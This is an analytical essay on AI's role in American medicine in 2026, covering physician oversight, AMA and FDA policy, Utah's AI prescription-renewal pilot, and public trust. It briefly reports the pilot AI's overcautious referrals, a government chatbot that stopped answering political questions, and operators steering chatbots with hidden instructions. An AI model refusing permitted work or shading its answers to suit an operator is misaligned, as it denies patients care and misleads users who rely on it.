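Counsel Health's *Beyond Legacy Care* uses emergency departments to make the commercial case for AI. It says that up to 60% of emergency visits may be non-urgent or unnecessary, and that visits from which patients went straight home cost $80 billion in 2021, at about $750 each. Those figures imply about 107 million visits, most of the emergency visits Americans make in a year, so the $80 billion must include many that were necessary. If 60% of the 107 million visits were avoidable and cost the average amount, the waste would be $48 billion. AI would save less than that because some of the patients would still need to see someone. Many visits also look unnecessary only after a doctor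 has ruled out an emergency such as a heart attack.

Established companies are moving in the same direction more slowly. Smith, the internist who works at an Amazon clinic, has watched the company introduce its own health AI there since January 2026. Epic is exploring AI agents for routine visits to reduce appointment delays (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). Epic has an advantage over a ring company because its software already holds patient records in many American health systems.

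Physicians' views on AI in medicine vary more than the joint statement suggests. In *‘We Can’t Afford All These Humans’*, an interview by Walker and Gorenstein (2026), Robert Wachter is cautiously optimistic that AI will bring a golden age of medicine. Part of the case, as the title indicates, is that the present system costs too much to staff.

Doctors in ordinary practices have a financial reason to worry even if no AI replaces them. If an AI company took the invented clinic's 20 simplest visits, the clinic would lose 11% of its work but 20% of its income, assuming every visit earned the same fee. Complicated visits actually earn higher fees, which would reduce the loss, but quick visits often help pay for the long ones. The remaining 80 patients would also be harder cases on average, so the doctors would have a more tiring week and earn less.

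The public may not save much either. PitchBook's *AI Will Deliver Care to Billions and Break the System* (2026), a research note for investors, projects that AI will at first increase the use of care, and that costs will rise more than use. Even if AI displaces a large amount of clinicians' work, PitchBook expects spending to remain above its baseline until 2040. A 14-year forecast could easily be wrong, but the mechanism is plausible. An AI visit that costs a few dollars and has no wait will attract people who would never have booked an appointment, and some of them will then need a scan.

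## Judgement, responsibility and physician oversight

McKinsey's estimate is about which tasks AI can perform. The physician groups are more concerned with which decisions AI should make without a doctor, and they could accept McKinsey's figure in full without changing their position. Their case has four steps:

1. Good care requires judgement about a particular person.
2. Someone must answer for each decision.
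3. Only a physician can do both.
4. So AI must work under physician oversight, meaning that a physician reviews, and answers for, what it recommends or does.

The joint statement asserts the first two steps and implies the third. The best defence of the argument comes from two physicians, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard. Rodman worked on the emergency department study in which o1 beat two internists. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarizes the pair's October 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Parsons and Rodman accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and records, but reserve treatment decisions for clinicians, whose "enduring role is accountability".

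### Two kinds of judgement

Judgement can mean skill at estimating, for example, how likely a disease is or how much a drug will help. It can also mean weighing outcomes, such as deciding how much risk of one harm a person should accept to avoid another.

In a hypothetical example, a 78-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Among 100 patients like her, a blood thinner would reduce the number who have a stroke in the next year from four to two, but increase the number who have a serious bleed from one to four. The drug prevents two strokes and causes three serious bleeds, so she should take it only if she thinks a stroke is more than one and a half times as bad as a serious bleed.

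Estimating those four numbers takes skill, and AI may well do it better than her doctor. But the right treatment also depends on how she feels about strokes and bleeds, which medical texts don't contain, so two patients with identical records can need different treatment. She may fear a stroke more if she nursed her husband after one, or a bleed more if she lives alone and often falls.

Parsons and Rodman make this point about treatment in general, and add that real patients often differ from trial patients because they have several diseases at once or want something the trial didn't measure. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," they write. This also limits what AI's high scores for treatment show. A grader who sees only a written case can reward the choice that suits most patients, but can't tell whether it suits this patient unless the case records what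 she wants.

However, doctors also deviate out of habit, or because they haven't read the latest guideline, and their changes can make a good AI's decisions worse. A deviation is easier to defend if the doctor can name a fact about the patient that justifies it, such as that she falls twice a month, than if the doctor has just never liked the drug.

The patient's values are the ones that count, so one reply to the physicians is that the woman could tell a chatbot how she feels about strokes and bleeds, and it might apply her answer more faithfully than a doctor who guesses. But people seldom arrive knowing how many bleeds they would risk to avoid a stroke. She may answer differently if she hears that the drug halves her risk of stroke than if she hears that it helps two patients in 100. Whoever explains the choice influences it, whether chatbot or doctor. A doctor who knows her may notice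 that she is agreeing out of politeness, or that her son is doing all the talking. That gives doctors an advantage, at least when they have time to use it, but others can also help her decide.

### Who can answer for a decision

A doctor who is responsible for a decision has to explain it and deal with the consequences, and may lose money or a licence if it was careless. A language model can explain a decision and suggest what to do when it goes wrong, but it has no money or licence to lose.

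Parsons and Rodman write that a clinician who will answer for the result "weighs options differently than a system with nothing to ...". They think clinicians who expect to see the patient again also consider which choices would preserve the relationship if things go badly.

This is plausible, but having something to lose can also lead a doctor to make a worse decision. BMJ Future Health (2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the AI's finding, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the reasons and reassure the patient, and they risk a lawsuit if the AI turns out to be right. The doctor therefore has a personal incentive to order the biopsy, even if the patient would be better off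 without it.

A second reply is that companies can be held responsible for AI. A company can pay damages, carry insurance, and correct a fault for every patient at once, which no doctor can do. The AMA wants developers to share liability for AI's mistakes, so it already accepts that physicians aren't the only ones who can be legally responsible. But a company that handles millions of decisions may treat an occasional lawsuit as a routine expense. Compensation two years later also doesn't help a patient who has a bad reaction tonight and needs someone to change the treatment.

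The third step is too narrow in another way, because physicians aren't the only clinicians who make such decisions and answer for them. Nurse practitioners can prescribe without a physician's supervision in roughly half the states.

Even if the first three steps were true, they wouldn't show that a physician has to review every decision. The director of a hospital laboratory is responsible for thousands of routine blood results that software releases without anyone reading them. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock without anyone's approval. In both cases, people chose the technology, set its limits and remain responsible for its use. The physicians' argument is therefore a good argument for having a responsible person behind every medical AI system. Whether that person should also approve each decision depends on how many mistakes this would catch.

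### When review is only a signature

A doctor who approves 100 of an AI system's decisions an hour has 36 seconds for each. In an essay on AI-written notes, KevinMD (2026) describes the routine as "Click. Review. Sign." and objects that signing a note isn't the same as writing it. According to the essay, accountability quietly passes to whoever signed, because the AI can't hold a licence or testify in court.

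Parsons and Rodman's own standard rules out this kind of review. They say that a clinician really owns a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in the outcome. A doctor who meets that standard can't save much time by using AI, because reasoning about the decision is most of the work.

In an invented example, AI makes 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are wrong. Three ways of reviewing them have very different results:

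| Review | Doctor's time | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision, five minutes each | 83 hours | 15 |
| Every decision, 30 seconds each | 8 hours | 2 |
| The 100 riskiest decisions, five minutes each | 8 hours | 7 or 8 |

The last row assumes that half the mistakes are among the 100 riskiest decisions and that, as in the first row, the doctor catches three quarters of the mistakes in the decisions they review. The quick review of everything catches the fewest mistakes, although it looks the most reassuring because a physician has approved every decision. It also makes 1,000 patients wait for a signature.

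The third approach requires a way to identify risky decisions. A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to risk, so fixed rules about the drug and the patient's condition would probably be safer.

According to epocrates, an ethics paper from the American College of Physicians, which signed the joint statement, says autonomous AI should be rare, be confined to low-risk, low-complexity decisions, and always allow a clinician to step in. The paper also treats deskilling as an ethical problem, not only an educational one, because it can harm patients.

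### The AMA's policies in 2026

The AMA's position became firmer during 2026, though the proposals in its documents vary. A resolution that the AMA (2026) received in March proposed model legislation stating that AI will not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. The resolution also sought to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

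The resolution the AMA's House of Delegates passed on June 9 was milder. *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), a MedPage Today report, says the resolution requires the AMA's leaders to seek laws under which AI tools work within a physician-led team, "at the direction of the treating physician". The tools must also have auditable data showing they are safe and effective. The resolution called only for further study of licences for autonomous AI.

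In the debate, Avani Patel, a physician from Mississippi, retold another delegate's story about an AI program that misread a laboratory report. The program mistook the patient's level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. The figure was 11.2, and the program diagnosed diabetes. This is a good example of useful review because a doctor reading the report could catch the mistake in seconds, though a simple software check might catch it too.

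Leanna Knight, a delegate from Rhode Island, warned that companies may deploy AI disproportionately in underserved communities, leaving vulnerable patients with "algorithmic care instead of direct physician evaluation". This is a serious risk if AI displaces doctors who would otherwise have treated those patients, but a weaker objection where there are already too few doctors.

LaTasha Seliby Perkins, speaking for the American Academy of Family Physicians, preferred more study to a resolution. She said the academy supports AI where physicians can verify its output. Two of the other five groups that signed the joint statement have different positions on oversight. The AMA wants the treating physician to direct the AI, and the internists would allow it to act alone in a few simple cases.

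Other policies from the same meeting concern insurers. The AMA opposes replacing a physician's review with AI when a health plan decides whether to cover treatment. It wants plans to disclose the clinical logic and evidence behind a refusal, and it wants audits every year and after significant changes to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines. Oversight is easier to justify here than in much of medicine because an insurer saves money when it refuses coverage, and a patient can't contest a refusal without knowing the reason.

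The June resolution goes further than the joint statement, which only objects to how Kennedy and others described AI. A patient who uploads a record to a chatbot at home isn't using AI at the direction of the treating physician, so if lawmakers applied the resolution's wording to consumer chatbots, they would rule out what Kennedy is recommending. The delegates were probably thinking of tools that diagnose and prescribe, but the wording isn't limited to them.

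The August framework, the AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), is more flexible. It lists five enduring responsibilities: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and advancing the profession. It states that the aim is not to preserve every task physicians perform today, and that physicians should help define where human oversight "remains essential", which implies that it is not essential everywhere.

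The joint statement's description of what doctors do closely follows this framework. The framework includes balancing competing risks and reflecting each patient's preferences and goals under clinical judgement, so it covers both kinds of judgement. But it asserts that patients will rely on physicians for accountability "that technology alone cannot" provide without explaining why a company, or a clinician who isn't a physician, couldn't provide it.

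In the title of a separate release, the AMA urges readers not to call AI "doctor", and the release distinguishes AI as a supporting tool from the practice of medicine. The name matters because a patient who thinks a chatbot is a licensed doctor may trust it too much. But the name doesn't settle which tasks count as practicing medicine, and Utah has let AI take part in one that its medical licensing board says does.

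On October 13, two weeks after the joint statement, the AMA published a framework for agentic AI, which can carry out a series of actions by itself. *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) gives the framework's principle in its title. Under this principle, AI could earn some authority, which the joint statement's plea to "move carefully" also allows. In November, new policy from the AMA's interim meeting held that AI cannot be licensed as a physician, according to the AMA's article *Who can be licensed as a physician?* The two positions are compatible if AI may earn authority over particular tasks but never the general authority of a physician's licence.

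### Oversight by the FDA

If a doctor can't check every decision, more depends on what regulators check before an AI system reaches patients. On August 18, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of Kennedy's department, released a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that one part of the proposed risk framework scores how independently the AI acts. The scale runs from providing information, to directing someone to act, to acting under supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The FDA's paper contains 26 questions. It does not change policy or address whether existing law would allow the agency to use these approaches.

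A system that suggests possible diagnoses to a doctor would score low on that scale, and one that renews prescriptions by itself would score high. This fits the physicians' argument, because a decision that no human checks needs stronger evidence beforehand. In its own proposals to the agency, the AMA called for oversight based on risk, which would give regulators a way to apply the joint statement's request that patient safety guide AI's development.

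The FDA also considered assessing AI much as physicians are assessed, Owens reported. DHInsights (2026) describes the idea as a kind of board exam, with a comparison against average clinicians and monitoring afterwards. An exam is a reasonable test of judgement as a skill, but it can't show how well the AI finds out what a particular patient wants, or make anyone responsible for the result. Doctors also have years of supervised practice after their exams, and a licensing board can suspend them. Monitoring could provide some of the same protection for AI if the FDA is willing to withdraw systems that perform badly. A company can also replace a model overnight, so the agency would have to decide which changes require a new exam.

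The FDA plans to develop a policy and accepted comments until October 19. Patients, health care providers and device companies filed hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). In July an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots. Until the FDA has a policy, states and companies are largely deciding for themselves how much evidence is enough.

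### How physicians use AI themselves

The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February of that year, shows that doctors are open to AI. The widely quoted figure of 81% overstates confirmed adoption, because it covers "any awareness or use" of AI in the physician's practice. It combines the 72% who had adopted at least one of 17 listed uses with the 9% who weren't sure which uses their practice offered. Even 72% is a large increase from 38% in 2023.

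| Use of AI | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Most of this is reading and writing, which a physician can check fairly easily. The 17% who use AI to help with diagnosis are a share of everyone who answered the question, including those who don't use AI. Among physicians, 76% said AI gives them an advantage in caring for patients, but 40% were as concerned as they were excited, and 88% were at least mildly concerned about losing skills. Physicians in their first ten years of practice worried more about losing skills.

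Physicians' views on patients' use of AI are less strict than the June resolution. Most accept that patients will ask AI about their health, and consider it beneficial for general questions about health and medications. But many would rather patients avoided it for tasks that need clinical judgement, and nearly half would never want them to use it to interpret X-rays, scans or pathology results. Reading a patient's results is a large part of what Kennedy wants AI to do, so the uses these physicians accept are closer to those in Medicare's modest guide than to those in his speech.

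AI use had grown further by autumn. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) covers a survey published on November 12 by Doximity, an online network for doctors. More than half of physicians said they use AI daily, and they increasingly use it for clinical questions as well as paperwork. They remained worried about its accuracy and its effect on trainees. Doximity sells AI tools to doctors, and its survey isn't directly comparable with the AMA's, so the difference between their results is only a rough measure of growth.

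### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying out the arrangement that the AMA opposes. In January 2026 it became the first state to let an AI system legally take part in prescription renewal decisions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The system belongs to Doctronic, a health technology company. Stanford's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company, under a state scheme that relaxes rules for promising AI products.

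A patient confirms their identity on Doctronic's website. The chatbot asks about the prescription and the patient's medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. According to Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), 190 drugs were eligible.

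The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the harm a mistake can do. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change the treatment or renew controlled substances. Doctronic also excluded all injectable drugs. Human review decreases over three phases. In the first, a licensed practitioner authorizes every renewal. In the second, the company checks 10% of cases, and in the third it checks a random sample.

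The programme was still in its first phase in August, so it had not yet tested care without a physician in each decision. Doctronic's physicians had reviewed the AI's work for five months, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results as percentages. For 1,000 requests, they come to roughly this:

| AI's recommendation | Physicians' view | Requests |
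|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Don't renew, refer to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
| Don't renew, refer to a doctor | Overly cautious | 87 |

These figures are encouraging. The AI made about four times as many overcautious referrals as renewals that neither physician approved, and overcaution is the better kind of error for a new system. But the figures may somewhat overstate the AI's performance. A second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had asked for more information, so this could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. Utah has started an independent review.

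The physicians also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so they would probably have approved the widower's pills too. Similarly, a pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) said that Doctronic's AI, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure the blood pressure of a patient taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

The physicians also disagreed with each other. When the first physician withheld approval for a renewal, the second agreed with the AI about two times in three. Some of the first physicians' caution may have been useful, but a check is a weak safeguard when its result depends on who does it.

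The AMA objects that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes". The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) made the same case in a letter of April 20, arguing that every refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. It asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board had learned of the programme only after it went live. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted the next day, in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. Perrone reported that the programme's own oversight board had five AI specialists and no doctors. The state has since set up a working group with the medical board.

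The board is right about what a good renewal involves, but doctors don't always do all of it. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a refill from a one-line request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the AI's information with what clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription, as part of considering whether the AI should need access to the patient's existing record. That is fairer than comparing the AI with an ideal appointment. Delay can also harm patients, who may run out of blood pressure pills while waiting to be seen.

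Blood thinners are the most worrying drugs on the list. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the medical board, told Perrone that they become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The woman with atrial fibrillation may have been right to take one in January, but if she has an ulcer by July, her risk of bleeding is higher than four in 100. The chatbot can include a question about ulcers, but she may not know she has one. A doctor might notice that she is pale and order a blood test.

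Doctronic's evidence from before the launch doesn't help much with such cases. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* reports the company's claim that its treatment plans matched physicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Perrone found that in the company's own paper on 500 telehealth consultations, Doctronic's diagnoses matched doctors' 80% of the time. Neither figure is about renewals. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania who isn't opposed to AI prescribing, said Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

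About three months in, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state. Doctronic analyzed cases in which its AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed and, using a published framework, rated the risk minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers found that the system may be vulnerable to people trying to trick it, though Utah's AI office thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

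A lack of incidents while doctors authorize every renewal can't show what will happen when they stop. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, reviewers would need to examine about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case. If they examined 10% of renewals, there would have been about 30,000 by then, and about 30 would have caused serious harm. Utah would learn more, and sooner, by tracking outcomes for all the patients, including hospital visits and missed doses, and comparing them with outcomes for similar patients whose own clinics renewed their prescriptions.

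The state can also vary the review by drug. Under the American College of Physicians' rule, AI might renew a stable patient's cholesterol pills on its own, while a physician would still decide whether to renew a blood thinner. Utah has moved partly in that direction. It removed several drugs from the list over safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats, but blood thinners were still on it in July.

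## Trust in doctors and the interests on each side

Physician oversight protects patients only if they listen to the physician. A woman on a blood thinner who distrusts her doctor may stop taking the drug, or never mention the stomach pain that should have led to a blood test. The joint statement's warning that claims like Kennedy's "risk undermining patients' trust" therefore concerns a serious harm. The warning is also a prediction about how people behave, so it can be tested against evidence.

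Trusting a doctor means relying on advice you can't fully check, knowing that it could harm you if it is wrong. A doctor deserves that trust if they are competent and act in your interest. Patients can misjudge this, for example by trusting a friendly doctor who prescribes out of habit or distrusting a blunt one who is usually right. Polls measure how much people trust doctors, so finding out how much of that trust is deserved requires studies of doctors' decisions and patients' health.

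### Whom Americans trust on health

Americans trust their own doctors more than any other source of health information. Advisory Board's *See how American trust in healthcare is falling, in 5 charts* (2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 1,310 adults by KFF, a health research organization. In it, 85% trusted their doctor a great deal or a fair amount, down from 93% in June 2023. Kennedy became health secretary in February 2025, so nothing he said in office can explain that fall. KFF's July 2026 polling dashboard still lists doctors and other providers as the most trusted source among supporters of every party.

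Trust in the profession as a whole seems weaker. In large surveys by Roy Perlis and colleagues, the share of adults with a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. This measure is stricter than KFF's, which also counts "a fair amount" of trust, but people often distrust a profession while liking the member they know. Kennedy's phrase "any doctor in the country" refers to the whole profession, so it would probably lower people's trust in doctors generally before it lowered their trust in their own doctor.

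Federal health agencies, which most people know only through the news, have lost trust much faster. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of Kennedy's department, issues the national vaccine recommendations. The de Beaumont Foundation and Harvard polled 2,205 adults in 2026 and found that trust in the CDC's health advice had stayed around 75% from 2022 to 2025, then dropped to 50% in a year. Among Democrats, it dropped from 92% to 34%.

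In a March 2026 poll by Axios (2026) and Ipsos, 70% of respondents had little or no trust in health information from Kennedy. KFF's dashboard shows that roughly six in ten Republicans trust him, compared with three in ten or fewer among independents and Democrats.

Far fewer people trust AI than trust doctors, but most people who use it for health advice trust it. In a poll of 1,343 adults in February and March 2026, KFF (2026) found that 69% of those who had used AI for advice on their physical health trusted it to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. Since 29% of adults had used it this way, about a third of all adults trusted it. In a June survey of 3,488 adults, nearly all users found chatbots' health information helpful (Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*).

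Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, found that only 4% of people who use AI for health information strongly trust its accuracy. Their West Health-Gallup survey covered more than 5,500 adults in late 2025, according to HealthDay (2026). KFF's results are similar. Only 19% of people who had asked AI about their physical health were very satisfied with its answers, though 92% were at least somewhat satisfied.

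### Whether AI draws patients away from doctors

The physician groups' warning will come true only if people hear the claim that AI is better informed than doctors, believe it, trust their own doctors less as a result, and then act on that distrust in a way that harms them.

Many AI users believed something close to Kennedy's claim months before he made it. In KFF's March poll, 65% of people who used AI for health said a major or minor reason was that its information was as reliable as a provider's. But 58% of those who used AI for their physical health still followed up with a doctor or another provider.

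Young adults were less likely to follow up. Among those aged 18 to 29, 36% had used AI for physical health advice, and nearly six in ten of those users (21% of the age group) didn't see a provider afterwards. Some of them presumably didn't need a visit. Raynes and Maese estimate that about 14 million adults, or one in 20, have skipped a visit after using AI. Cost explains part of this. HealthDay reports that among people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 27% didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% couldn't afford one.

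These polls can't separate cause from effect. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care, who may rely on it because they have nobody else to ask. Researchers could test the effect of a claim like Kennedy's directly by showing it to some patients and a neutral text to others, then comparing how much the two groups trust their own doctors and whether they keep their appointments.

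An experiment by Moritz Reis and colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, similarly tested how people view doctors who use AI. About 1,300 American adults saw advertisements for fictitious family doctors, some of which mentioned that the doctor used AI. Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic, even when the AI only did administrative work. The differences were small, and participants judged the doctors only from advertisements. But the result raises a problem for Altman's proposal, because a doctor who checks AI before every diagnosis and tells patients so may lose some of their trust.

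People without a doctor they trust may have the most to lose. In a May 2026 poll of 2,480 adults, KFF (2026) found that 16% had no provider they trusted to answer their health questions. Of these, 46% thought it probably or definitely true that COVID-19 vaccines had killed more people than the virus, compared with 24% of people with a trusted provider. The connection remained after KFF adjusted for age, race and ethnicity, education, party and insurance. But people who reject vaccines may stop trusting doctors who recommend them, so the connection doesn't prove that trusted doctors correct false beliefs.

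The physician groups' warning is therefore plausible, but these polls are weak evidence that AI, or Kennedy's praise of it, has made patients trust their own doctors less.

### "Medical tyranny"

Kennedy thinks people defer to doctors too much. Perrone reported that he said at the summit that Americans would never again be "dominated by public officials who tell us: 'Trust the experts'", and that AI would free them from "medical tyranny". The best version of his argument is that people who can't check advice have to accept it on authority, that experts are sometimes all wrong at once, and that AI gives ordinary people a way to check what they are told.

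Medical experts have been wrong as a group before. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of children at high risk of allergies not to give them peanuts until age three. A chatbot built in 2005 would almost certainly have repeated this advice, because it was the recommendation in the medical literature. Doctors found the mistake by running a trial in Britain, which showed in 2015 that feeding peanuts to high-risk infants cut peanut allergy at age five by about four fifths.

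This supports Emanuel's objection that AI passes on what the profession has published. He also told Perrone that Kennedy "wants AI to mimic what he says", which good AI won't do. Wachter similarly said that democratizing medical knowledge means "disseminating the best science we have".

Hilliard, the HHS spokesperson, replied to Emanuel that people can also use AI to question their own health data. This is useful even if AI only relays what experts think. If a doctor prescribes an older patient an unsuitable sedative, the patient can learn from a chatbot that guidelines advise against it. The chatbot lets the patient check that doctor's decision by relaying the profession's advice.

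Using AI to check the profession itself is much harder. A patient who asks it whether doctors are wrong about measles vaccines will mostly get the doctors' own reasons and the studies they rely on. That can still be valuable, because the patient can examine the reasons instead of taking them on authority. But it won't free anyone from experts in the way Kennedy suggested in his speech. Hilliard defended a more modest use of AI than the one Kennedy described.

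### What chatbots answer on vaccines and diet

If Emanuel and Wachter are right, the leading chatbots should contradict Kennedy where he departs from medical consensus. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, did so on a website he was promoting, Realfood.gov, which explains the administration's new dietary guidelines and directs visitors to Grok. Mullin (2026) reported in *RFK Jr. Says Americans Need More Protein. His Grok-Powered Food Website Disagrees* that some of Grok's answers contradicted the guidelines. According to eMarketer's *New gov't nutrition hub promotes Grok as tool for food advice*, when a user asked whether credible science supported the revised food pyramid, Grok raised concerns about its emphasis on saturated fats and animal protein.

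BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* describes a more systematic test, in which researchers questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in February 2025 on five subjects that attract misinformation. Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* reports that 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic and 19.6% highly so. The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice, and all five companies have since released better models, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use today.

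The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Kennedy's best-known disagreement with doctors is over vaccines, on which the medical literature is large and consistent. He has also accused the FDA of suppressing stem cell treatments, for which clinics advertise far more benefits than trials have shown. Wachter's prediction that AI will reinforce medical advice probably holds best on subjects where doctors have published a lot and mostly agree.

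People who often ask AI about their health are more likely to believe some vaccine myths. In KFF's May poll, 35% of adults who used AI for health advice at least weekly thought it probably or definitely true that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of those who never did. The link remained after KFF adjusted for age, race and ethnicity, education and party. People who already doubt vaccines may be more inclined to ask a chatbot than a doctor, so chatbots may not have caused the difference.

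Experimental evidence suggests that AI can weaken such beliefs. In a 2024 study in *Science* by Thomas Costello and colleagues, about 2,200 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against it. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the researchers had told the model to argue for the accepted view, and an operator with other aims could instruct it differently.

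The government's own chatbot shows how much an operator can affect a chatbot's answers. President Trump launched America.gov on September 29, the day of the summit. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that it bases its answers on official government sources and that its developers had help from Gemini and Grok. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the chatbot at first contradicted Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, then stopped answering certain political questions, though it still debunked some of his other claims.

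The physician Céline Gounder asked the America.gov chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects for CBS News. She found that it got some right and some wrong (Gounder, 2026, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). Defend Public Health cites the paediatrician Paul Offit's view that the site gives false and biased information about vaccines.

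An operator can change a chatbot's answers without retraining the model. It can add instructions that users never see, block certain subjects, or limit the documents the model may search. Limiting the documents alone may change the chatbot's medical advice. In November 2025 the CDC rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism to cast doubt on the finding that vaccines don't cause autism. A chatbot that has to rely on official pages may repeat this, even if its underlying model was trained on medical literature that contradicts it. Whether Emanuel is right to be confident that good AI won't mimic Kennedy therefore depends on who runs it, and a patient who wants to escape the influence of public officials would need a chatbot those officials don't control.

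### The earlier conflict over vaccines

Kennedy and the medical societies had been fighting for more than a year when he praised AI. In June 2025 he dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee, and the AMA's delegates called for a Senate investigation. In July the paediatricians' and internists' groups, which later signed the joint statement, joined a lawsuit over his changes to COVID-19 vaccine recommendations. That month the AMA objected to reports that he planned to remove the members of the US Preventive Services Task Force, whose recommendations determine which screening tests most insurers must cover without charge.

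The dispute widened in January 2026, when the CDC announced changes to the childhood vaccine schedule. According to KFF, these changes and others from the previous autumn cut the number of diseases covered by routine vaccination from 17 to 11. BenefitsPRO (2026) reported that seven medical associations sued, and CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* reported that a federal judge in Boston temporarily blocked the changes.

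After all this, the groups were likely to hear Kennedy's praise of AI as another attack on doctors, so the mildness of their statement needs explaining. They had public support. In the Axios poll, 35% had more confidence in the American Academy of Pediatrics than in the CDC, while 8% had more confidence in the CDC. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,006 adults what they would do if the CDC's advice conflicted with that of a body like the AMA, TribLive reports. The public favoured the AMA on vaccines, according to TechTarget.

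The physician groups' tone was probably mild partly because many of Kennedy's supporters also trust their doctors. KFF's dashboard shows that slim majorities of parents who support the MAHA movement trust him on vaccines, but larger shares trust their child's paediatrician. A statement that attacked him by name might have pushed those parents to choose between him and their doctors.

### Who gains from each claim

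OpenAI and Anthropic were among the sponsors of the summit at which Kennedy praised AI. Sponsorship cost as much as $300,000, Perrone reported, and many sponsors got to speak alongside senior officials such as Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS. More than a dozen other sponsors had business pending before the government. *RFK Jr.'s Movement Now Has Corporate Sponsors* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico report that sponsors would also attend a private dinner with the speakers, including HHS officials.

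OpenAI's interest is especially direct. If failing to consult AI is malpractice, as Millon said and Altman reportedly said too, every doctor in the country needs a product like the one OpenAI sells. Medicare officials have also been talking to several chatbot companies, including Doctronic, according to Perrone.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from within Kennedy's movement. Robert Malone, a physician who has questioned the safety of mRNA vaccines and served on a federal vaccine panel under Kennedy, called the event "classic pay-to-play". In *The Capture of MAHA*, Malone (2026) objected above all to the absence of people such as doctors who had lost positions for speaking out, patients who say vaccines injured them, and small farmers. The people chosen to discuss affordability included an executive from UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer.

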